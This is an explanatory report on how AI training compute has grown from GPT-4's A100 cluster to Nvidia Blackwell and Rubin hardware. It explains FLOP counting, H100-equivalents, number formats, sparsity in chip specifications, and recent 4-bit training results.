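# The growth of AI training compute from GPT-4's cluster to Blackwell hardware, and how it is measured

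## What is being counted: operations, chips, clusters and training runs

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done to train one AI model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010 for the most notable models, and attributes most of that growth to larger machines. Developers seldom publish the amounts, so most figures are estimates that outsiders make from chip specifications, company accounts, satellite images and similar evidence.

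OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. OpenAI kept such details secret, but Patel and Wong (2023) gathered them from other sources in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. A summary that circulates as *GPT-4 Tokens* gives the size of the cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI site of late 2026, with computing capacity equal to about 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. GPT-4's A100s are equivalent to about 7,900 H100s.

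That is a ratio of nearly 190, but both figures behind it are uncertain. A later SemiAnalysis article gives a figure of about 20,000 A100s for GPT-4, which would raise the ratio to more than 230. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that on November 27 its staff raised the estimate for Colossus 2 from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000. The earlier estimate would give a ratio of about 140. The log lists the change as a revised estimate, separately from its entries for new construction.

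### Chips, speeds and quantities

Training or running a neural network (the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators) mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which is done by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. An ordinary processor handles a few pairs at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small circuits that do this in parallel, with fast memory close by to supply them with numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's GPUs (which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as its main examples. When a chip was missing from an existing hardware list, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to this kind of multiplication, high-bandwidth memory and support for the number formats common in AI training.

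Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP is a quantity, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. The two are easy to confuse in print because many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural of the quantity. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the role of hardware in AI forecasts, points out two other sources of confusion. The "petaflop/s-day" sounds like a speed but is a quantity, the work done in one day by a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Also, some writers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, so comparisons can be off by a factor of two.

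To get from a machine to a quantity of training compute takes four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Peak performance is the highest speed that a chip's specification allows. Utilization is the share of that peak which a training run turns into useful arithmetic for the model; the usual measure is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. For GPT-4, *GPT-4 Tokens* gives 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days and an MFU of 32% to 36%. An A100 has a peak of about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With the middle values, 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and 34%, the product is

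25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The published total is 2.15 × 10^25. The low and high ends of the ranges give about 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25.

Estimates of the same total can assume different inputs. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) repeat the figures of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days but put the number of A100s at about 20,000, which implies utilization of 40% to 44%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which account is right, and their agreement on the total isn't independent confirmation because both come from the same firm.

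Utilization stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because parts break. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes GPT-4's low utilization partly to the number of failures that forced the run to restart from a saved copy. Patel and Nishball put the best utilization on H100s in 2024 at about 35% for 8-bit arithmetic and 40% for 16-bit, when training models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They calculate that 100,000 H100s running at the 8-bit rate would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and could repeat GPT-4's training in four days.

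### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed depends on the number format, or precision, which is how many bits it uses to store each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number carries two to four. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits to multiply and take less time to move, so the same chip can process more of them per second. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, and between 2019 and 2025 training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic, as Pilz and colleagues describe. Some of the short formats hold whole numbers, so operations on them are not strictly floating-point, but most writers still call them FLOP.

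Comparisons of peak speed can mislead if they ignore the number format. Patel and Nishball say a cluster of 100,000 H100s has 31.5 times the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster, but they compare 8-bit operations on the new chips with 16-bit operations on the old ones. Using 16-bit operations for both, their numbers give a ratio of about 16. The larger ratio is fair only if the new training run uses 8-bit arithmetic.

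The H100-equivalent (H100e) is meant to put different chips on a common scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its peak 8-bit operations per second, taken from its specification sheet, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The H100 figure is for "dense" arithmetic, which excludes the extra speed some chips can claim by skipping zeros. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 H100e. Epoch AI's sales table converts 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100e, or 0.315 each. The figure of 7,900 H100e for GPT-4's cluster uses this factor.

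H100-equivalents (H100e) therefore measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors as 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each. After the November revision, the site's 1,475,000 H100e correspond to roughly 585,000 chips, of which about 475,000 are B300s and about 110,000 are an earlier type. Colossus 2 has nearly 190 times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster because it has about 23 times as many chips, and they are about 8 times as fast on average.

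The scale is also based on peak speed. Two machines with the same H100e can differ in memory, networking and the utilization their owners achieve, and a chip's fast 8-bit arithmetic counts in full even where its users train in 16-bit.

### The generations of hardware

Nvidia has supplied most of the chips covered in this report. The table shows when each Nvidia generation first sold in quantity and its weight on the H100e scale. The shares of installed performance come from Pilz and colleagues and refer to the machines in their dataset.

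| Nvidia chip | First sales in quantity | Place in the market | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | Over 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021 | n/a |
| A100 | 2020 | Most common chip by 2023 | 0.32 |
| H100 | Late 2022 | Over half of installed performance by July 2024 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 2024 | An H100 with more and faster memory | 1.0 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Around the end of 2024 | Largely displaced the H100 and H200 in sales during 2025 | 2.5 |
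| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Mid-2025 | Majority of the computing capacity Nvidia sold by early 2026 | 2.5 |
| Rubin | August to October 2026 | In early deliveries | n/a |

GB200 and GB300 refer to B200 and B300 chips paired with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. The Blackwell sales shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Epoch AI assumes that a chip is running in a data center between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books its sale. A large site can take longer. Blackwell sales began around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster at Colossus 2, made up of GB200s, to October 2025.

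Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, had only just arrived in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. On November 17 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 of the new chips, had shipped. The new platform brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 25, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president responsible for large-scale computing, said on December 1 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 chips (Park, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, in Korean). Colossus 2 still consists of Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI.

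Google and Amazon use chips of their own design alongside Nvidia's. Google has run TPUs in its data centers since 2015 and has trained models on them since the second generation, in 2017. It publishes little about where they are, and Pilz and colleagues warn that their dataset covers TPUs poorly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e. Amazon made its first Trainium chips available to cloud customers in 2022 and Trainium2 in late 2024, and by early 2026 it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

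### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

The compute of a training run is the total number of operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run can use more compute because the cluster is larger or because training lasts longer, so the total alone does not show how large the cluster was.

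A cluster, or AI supercomputer, is a set of chips that can train one model together. Its size can be stated as a number of chips or as a computing speed. Pilz and colleagues require a cluster to be on one contiguous campus. Patel and Nishball write that people in the industry also generally mean a campus when they speak of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, because in 2024 no single data center building could supply the roughly 150 megawatts that so many chips need. The leading cluster in March 2025 was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

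The capacity of a site is defined more loosely. Epoch AI counts as one data center any group of buildings that are near each other, with about 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together". The comparison between GPT-4's A100s and Colossus 2 is therefore between a cluster and a site. It shows how much hardware is in one place, but it does not establish that anyone has trained a model on all of Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor all use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the same warning for every site on its list, since an operator can partition a facility or run many jobs in it at once. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one model for 95 days at 35% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, it would perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 17 times the estimate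 for Grok 4.

The world stock is the capacity of all AI chips in existence. In practice, researchers estimate it by adding up sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the dedicated AI chips that the major designers have sold or shipped, including those not yet installed. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total at more than 15 million H100e. A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, used 20.2 million for chips sold through 2025, so a stock figure needs both the date it refers to and the date of the estimate. The same analysis found 5.2 million H100e in operation at the sites it tracked at the end of March 2026, so its coverage, the share of existing capacity that a dataset includes, was 26%.

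Additions are the capacity that manufacturers sell, or operators install, in a given period, usually a quarter. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 have more capacity than all of Colossus 2. Additions and stock can grow at different rates. If a stock of 10 million H100e gains 5 million every year, additions stay constant, while the stock grows by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second.

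None of the five is a count of "training chips", because most AI chips can both train a model and run the finished model to answer users' requests (inference). Epoch AI describes the data centers it tracks as places to experiment on, train and deploy models. "Dedicated training compute" therefore describes how hardware is used, which an operator can change without changing the hardware. A company with more chips also doesn't necessarily train larger models. Patel and Nishball observed in mid-2024 that OpenAI had gained computing capacity since GPT-4 but had put most of it into smaller models that were cheaper to run. Satellite images and sales records can show that the chips exist, but not what they are used for.

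### Growth rates and doubling times

Some researchers report growth as a factor per year and others as the number of months it takes to double. At a constant rate one converts into the other:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Growth of 2.5 times a year gives 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or 9 months. Growth of 3.3 times a year gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or 7 months. The gap between the two looks slight in months but compounds quickly: after four years the slower rate has multiplied the starting amount by 39 and the faster by almost 119.

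Rounding matters for the same reason. A doubling time that rounds to seven months can mean growth of anywhere from 3.0 to 3.6 times a year.

The same growth rate can describe different quantities. Pilz and colleagues found that the peak speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI found that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown at about the same rate since 2024. Epoch AI also found that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the same doubling time for computing capacity worldwide since 2022. The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown faster than any of these, by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate, or a doubling roughly every five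 months.

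## Published chip specifications and the problem of number formats

Growth rates for chips, clusters and the world's stock of AI chips are all based on the peak speeds that chipmakers publish, and most chips have several. Nvidia's figures for the B200 range from 2,250 trillion to 18,000 trillion operations per second, depending on the number format and on whether the count includes operations that the chip skips. These figures are all correct, but comparing one kind of figure for an old chip with another kind for a new one can make a sevenfold improvement look sixtyfold.

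### Why shorter numbers are faster

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a string of significant digits. To multiply two of them, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the digits. As in long multiplication, it multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so the size of the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP16, a common 16-bit format, has 11 significant binary digits, so multiplying two FP16 numbers takes 121 one-digit products. E4M3, the main 8-bit format, has 4 significant digits and needs only 16 products.

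The chip's wires and memory shrink more slowly, only in proportion to the length of the numbers, because they have to carry every bit. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed of Nvidia's designs, since the same wires can then deliver twice as many numbers at a time. Nvidia's slides on the A100 list 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit, 1,248 trillion with 4-bit and 4,992 trillion with 1-bit. In each case, the speed multiplied by the number of bits is 4,992 trillion.

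The step from 32 to 16 bits was bigger. The A100 does 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed, but most of that gap comes from using different circuits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic runs on general-purpose units, while 16-bit arithmetic can use Tensor Cores, which multiply small tables of numbers in a single step. Tensor Cores can also take 32-bit numbers and round them to a format called TF32 before multiplying, which gives 156 trillion operations per second. Of the sixteenfold gap, Tensor Cores therefore account for a factor of 8 and shorter numbers for a factor of 2.

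Only the numbers being multiplied are in the short format. Chips add up the products in a longer format, usually 32-bit, because small rounding errors would otherwise build up over sums of thousands of terms. Training a model "in 8-bit" therefore still uses many 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

### Sparsity

Trained neural networks contain many parameters close to zero, and engineers can often set some of them to exactly zero without much harm. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can exploit this if the zeros follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Software stores the other two values, each with a small tag that records its position. The chip uses the tags to select the matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. It finishes in half the time, and Nvidia still counts all four multiplications, so the advertised speed doubles.

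Sparsity rarely helps in training a large language model. The parameters change at every step, nobody knows in advance which will end up near zero, and forcing half of them to zero limits what the model can learn. Developers normally train without sparsity, which is called dense training. Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI both count only dense speeds.

Nvidia doesn't report chip speeds consistently. Its A100 datasheet lists both dense and sparse speeds, with the dense one first. Its H100 datasheet lists only the sparse speeds, marked with an asterisk, of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. The footnote for the asterisk in an earlier version of that sheet from Nvidia (2024), which uses rounder numbers, reads: "Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity". Halving the 8-bit figure gives 1,979 trillion, the same as the 16-bit speed with sparsity, so it is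 easy to copy the number into the wrong column.

The labels "training" and "inference" don't show whether a figure assumes sparsity either. Nvidia's specifications for the DGX B300, a server with eight B300 chips, list 72 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for "FP8 training". Nvidia's component table for the same eight chips shows that this figure assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is 36 petaflops.

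### The published speeds

The table gives each chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, first without sparsity and then with it. Nvidia's HGX page lists totals for boards of eight B200 or B300 chips, so the table shows one-eighth of each total. The GB200 row comes from Exxact, a reseller that lists totals for a rack of 72 chips.

| Chip | 16-bit, dense / sparse | 8-bit, dense / sparse | 4-bit, dense / sparse |
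|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 / 624 | 624 / 1,248 (integers only) | 1,248 / 2,496 (integers only) |
| H100 (SXM version) | 990 / 1,979 | 1,979 / 3,958 | n/a |
| B200 on an HGX board | 2,250 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 9,000 | 9,000 / 18,000 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 2,500 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 / 20,000 |
| B300 on an HGX board | 2,250 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 9,000 | 13,500 / 18,000 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 / n/a | 17,500 / n/a | 35,000 / 50,000 |

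Chips with the same name can have different peak speeds. The PCIe version of the H100, a card that fits an ordinary server, has about three quarters of the peak speed of the SXM version. A B200 is 11% faster in a GB200 rack than on an HGX board. Epoch AI gives the GB200 a weight of 2.53 H100e, which matches the faster version (5,000 divided by 1,979). The same calculation gives 2.27 for the HGX version. Nvidia notes that the A100's peak rates assume the "boost clock", the chip's highest clock speed.

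A claim about a chip's speed may apply to only one number format, as happened with the B300. At its launch, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* called it 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in dense 4-bit arithmetic and noted that Nvidia had not made clear whether other formats had improved. Nvidia's table shows that on an HGX board the other formats did not improve. The B300's 4-bit speed with sparsity is also the same as the B200's, so sparsity raises the B300's 4-bit figure by a third instead of doubling it.

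It also matters whether an 8-bit format holds integers or floating-point numbers. The only 8-bit format the A100 supports is integer, but developers who train in 8-bit use floating-point numbers. Nvidia's B300 does integer arithmetic at about a twenty-fourth of the B200's speed but matches it in 8-bit floating point. Comparing the two chips by their "INT8" speeds would therefore make the newer B300 seem far slower.

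Dense 16-bit throughput rose from 312 teraFLOP/s on the A100 to 2,250 on the B200, a factor of 7.2. Comparing the A100's 312 with the B200's headline figure of 18,000 gives a factor of 58, and comparing it with the GB200's 20,000 gives 64. The extra factor of 8 comes from three doublings: from 16-bit to 8-bit, from 8-bit to 4-bit, and from dense to sparse. A developer who trains in 16-bit gets none of these doublings, and one who trains in 8-bit gets only the first.

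### What counts as one GPU

Part of the sevenfold improvement comes from using more silicon. The A100 and H100 each have one large die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. A B200 has two, joined in one package so that software can treat them as a single processor. The HGX version of the B200 is 2.27 times as fast as an H100 in dense 16-bit arithmetic, but only 1.14 times as fast per die.

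Nvidia has changed whether it calls a package or a single die a GPU. It sold the GB200 rack as the NVL72, for its 72 packages. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that counting packages had been a mistake. Nvidia then announced the next generation's rack, which also has 72 packages, as the Vera Rubin NVL144. By 2026 it had returned to counting packages and renamed that rack the NVL72. The eight-package version of Rubin is now the HGX Rubin NVL8. "144 GPUs" in a 2025 announcement and "72 GPUs" in a 2026 one may therefore describe the same machine. Totals in operations per second avoid this problem because they are the same under either count.

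### Nvidia's comparisons between generations

Nvidia's comparisons often change the number format along with the chip. A table reproduced by Wccftech lists the A100 as up to 20 times faster than its predecessor, the V100. That figure compares the V100's ordinary 32-bit speed, 15.7 trillion operations per second, with the A100's TF32 speed on Tensor Cores with sparsity, 312 trillion. When both chips use 16-bit Tensor Cores without sparsity, the speedup in the same table is 2.5 times.

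Nvidia says in its introduction to the H100 that the chip's Tensor Cores are up to 6 times as fast as the A100's. Each of the H100's basic processing units is twice as fast as the A100's in the same number format, and four times as fast when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit. Nvidia attributes the rest of the gain to more units and higher clock speeds. The datasheets list 1,979 teraflops for the H100 in 8-bit and 312 for the A100 in 16-bit, a ratio of 6.3. When both chips use 16-bit, the ratio is 3.2.

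In March 2024 Huang applied the same kind of comparison to a whole training run. He said that training a model of GPT-4's reported size, 1.8 trillion parameters, would take about 8,000 Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) running for 90 days, or 2,000 Blackwell GPUs for the same time. He did not name a number format. If the run needs the 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP that SemiAnalysis estimated for GPT-4, the formula for training compute gives the utilization that each machine would have to reach:

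utilization = 2.15 × 10^25 / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × 7.78 million seconds)

| Machine | At 16-bit peak | At 8-bit peak | At 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 H100s | 35% | 17% | n/a |
| 2,000 B200s (GB200 version) | 55% | 28% | 14% |

The Hopper figure looks realistic for 16-bit training, since Patel and Nishball put the best utilization on H100s at about 40% in that format. The Blackwell figure would require 55% utilization in 16-bit, which is well above that, but a plausible 28% in 8-bit. The simplest reading is that Huang compared 16-bit training on the old chips with 8-bit training on the new ones. A GB200 has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 in the same format, and 5 times when the GB200 uses 8-bit and the H100 uses 16-bit. That is enough for a fourfold saving in chips even at lower utilization. He could also have assumed 8-bit on both, with much better networking on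 Blackwell. The numbers fit either assumption, but they don't support the idea that one Blackwell chip does the work of four Hoppers when nothing else changes.

For Rubin, Nvidia again projects training with a quarter as many GPUs, this time compared with the B200. A Rubin chip is 3.9 times as fast as an HGX B200 when both use dense 4-bit arithmetic or both use 8-bit, but only 1.8 times as fast when both use 16-bit. On the same page, Nvidia projects that Rubin will generate text 10 times as fast, but according to the small print, this compares sparse 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin with dense 4-bit on the B200.

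In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told the Hot Chips conference that the speed of a single GPU at running AI models had risen about a thousandfold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at a time (such as those for Tensor Cores), 2.5 to better manufacturing processes and 2 to sparsity. His comparison ran from a 32-bit speed in 2012 to the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity. The factor of 16 matches the square rule for multiplier circuits, since the numbers became four times shorter.

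Excluding the gains from number formats and sparsity, Dally's breakdown leaves a 31-fold gain in ten years, or 1.41 times a year, compared with 2.0 times a year for the full thousandfold gain. Studies that hold the format fixed find rates close to the lower one. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.38 times a year in the 16-bit speed of AI chips and 1.28 times a year in their 32-bit speed.

### When a format counts for training

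A number format matters for training compute only once developers can use it for most of the multiplications in a large run without making the model noticeably worse. Chips tend to support a format well before then.

Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Micikevicius and colleagues as an early example. Its method used 16-bit numbers for the most computationally intensive operations and 32-bit numbers for the rest. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes one 16-bit format, BF16, as standard practice. BF16 has fewer significant digits than FP16 but covers the same range as a 32-bit number, so it can represent very large and very small values.

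The change to 8-bit is harder to date. Nvidia shipped the H100 with 8-bit floating-point support in 2022, but developers usually don't report which formats they use, and Pilz and colleagues say they are unsure when 8-bit training became widespread. The best-known public case is DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes it as the first model of that size trained successfully in 8-bit with a separate scale factor for each small block of numbers. DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and reported that their loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training.

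Eight-bit formats do more than speed up multiplication. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit saves about 16 gigabytes of memory per GPU and speeds up some of the traffic between chips. By September 2025, Nvidia's researchers were describing 8-bit training as widely adopted.

### Training in 4-bit

The 4-bit floating-point format can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVFP4, which Nvidia built into Blackwell, gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. If the largest number in a group is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005, and 0.03 is stored as 6. A neighbouring 0.012 becomes 2.4, which is rounded to 2 and read back as 0.010. Including the 8-bit scale factors, each number takes up 4.5 bits. A further 32-bit factor covers the whole table of numbers.

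Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports the first long test of the format. Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in an 8-bit format. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% towards the end, when the researchers reduced the size of each training step. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was worse at coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%. The researchers suspect that noise in the coding tests explains this difference, but they can't show it with only one run in each format.

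Training diverged (the loss rose instead of falling) when the researchers used 4-bit numbers in every linear layer, the layers that do most of the multiplying. They kept 16% of those layers, mostly at the end of the network, in the 16-bit format BF16. They also kept the master copy of the parameters in 32-bit, because each update is often too small to change a 4-bit number.

Two other measures deal with rounding. Gradients are the corrections that training applies to the parameters, and the researchers round them up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct. A value of 2.4 becomes 2 in 60% of cases and 3 in 40%. Ordinary rounding would give 2 every time, and the errors would add up over a long run. Before some of the multiplications, the researchers also mix neighbouring values using a random Hadamard transform, which cancels out afterwards. This keeps one very large number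 from pushing the rest of its group down to zero. Removing either measure made the results worse.

The layers left in higher precision limit the gain in speed. Nvidia lists 4-bit arithmetic as 4 times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and 6 times as fast on the GB300. If 85% of the work runs in 4-bit and 15% stays in 16-bit, the time on a GB200 falls to 0.15 + 0.85/4, or 36% of the original. The work then runs 2.8 times as fast on a GB200 and 3.4 times as fast on a GB300. In a standard benchmark, Nvidia finished a training task 1.9 times as fast with 512 Blackwell Ultra chips in NVFP4 as with 512 Blackwell chips.

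In 2026 Nvidia used the method to train models that it released. The first was Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token, according to *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network and several other kinds of layer in higher precision.

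A second full run in 16-bit would have been expensive, so Nvidia's researchers estimated the loss gap from shorter branches. They copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The average gap between the 4-bit run and these branches was below 0.4%. The final gap was 0.33% for the first branch, 0.34% for the second and 0.03% for the third. Training became unstable in both formats during the third comparison and the two losses converged, so the 0.03% doesn't show that 4-bit had caught up. The method probably also understates the gap, because every branch starts from parameters trained in 4-bit.

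*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) directly compares BF16 and NVFP4 training on smaller models. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion (3 billion active) on 1 trillion tokens each, in BF16 and in two versions of NVFP4. Their improved version of NVFP4 combines the best parts of several earlier methods and reduces the gap with BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.36 on the 30-billion-parameter model.

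| 4-bit run | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 test | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Full run in 8-bit | Under 1%, then slightly above 1.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | Short branches in 16-bit | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues, smaller model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Full run in 16-bit | Under 1.2% |
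| Agrusa and colleagues, larger model | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | Full run in 16-bit | Under 0.81% |

Agrusa and colleagues also found that when they used 4-bit precision in all layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, even their improved method diverged after about 300 billion tokens. The methods' ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Short trials of a 4-bit method can therefore reveal a severe failure but not a small, lasting loss of quality.

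Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so even a 1% gap in loss takes much more compute to close. In a scaling law that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of training compute. On that basis, closing a 1% gap would take about 22% more compute, and closing a 0.4% gap about 8% more. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that a speedup of 2 or more would easily make up for the loss of quality.

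Nobody has documented 4-bit training at the largest scale. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual approximation of 6 operations per active parameter per token. That is around 30% of the estimate for GPT-4 and a little over 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* mentions rumours that OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b in 4-bit, but says no public documentation exists.

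"4-bit" can also describe how a model stores its numbers rather than how it computes with them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek introduced 4-bit numbers only in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and used them mainly for the largest group of parameters. The chip multiplies these 4-bit parameters by 8-bit numbers, and on existing hardware its peak speed for this is the same as for multiplying 8-bit numbers together. The 4-bit format saved memory, but it would be wrong to count this work at the chip's 4-bit peak speed.

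### Choosing a common unit

Adding up the computing power of different chips requires choosing a number format, or a rule for picking one. Pilz and colleagues base their growth rates on dense 16-bit speed, which 92% of the machines in their analysis support. This leaves out the gains that developers made by moving to 8-bit. Using the fastest format each chip supports would instead make machines from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers trained in 8-bit then. Forecasts based on that measure would also assume that formats keep getting shorter. Pilz and colleagues use the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit speeds only to decide which machines are large enough to include, and they found that the two measures mostly gave similar trends.

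*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) plots each chip at the format that suits it best, usually 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point. This is sensible for the survey's main focus, which is running models on anything from sensors to data center systems. It is less useful for measuring growth in training compute, because two points on the same chart may refer to different formats.

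Epoch AI's H100e uses dense 8-bit speed for every chip. The US government took another route in its export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department defined Total Processing Performance (TPP) as

TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

with the format that gives the highest result. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China. The A100 scores 4,992 in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit alike, for the reason given earlier: every halving of the bits doubles its speed. A chipmaker can't raise a chip's TPP just by adding a shorter format that runs twice as fast.

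The next table applies these conventions to dense speeds, with the H100 set to 1 except in the last column. "Fastest format" includes 4-bit formats. The V100 figures come from Wccftech's table, and the TPU v4 row uses Google's published speed of 275 trillion operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit (H100e) | Fastest format | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2,000 |
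| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 4,992 |
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 4,400 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15,832 |
| B200 (GB200 version) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 40,000 |
| B300 (HGX version) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 54,000 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 140,000 |

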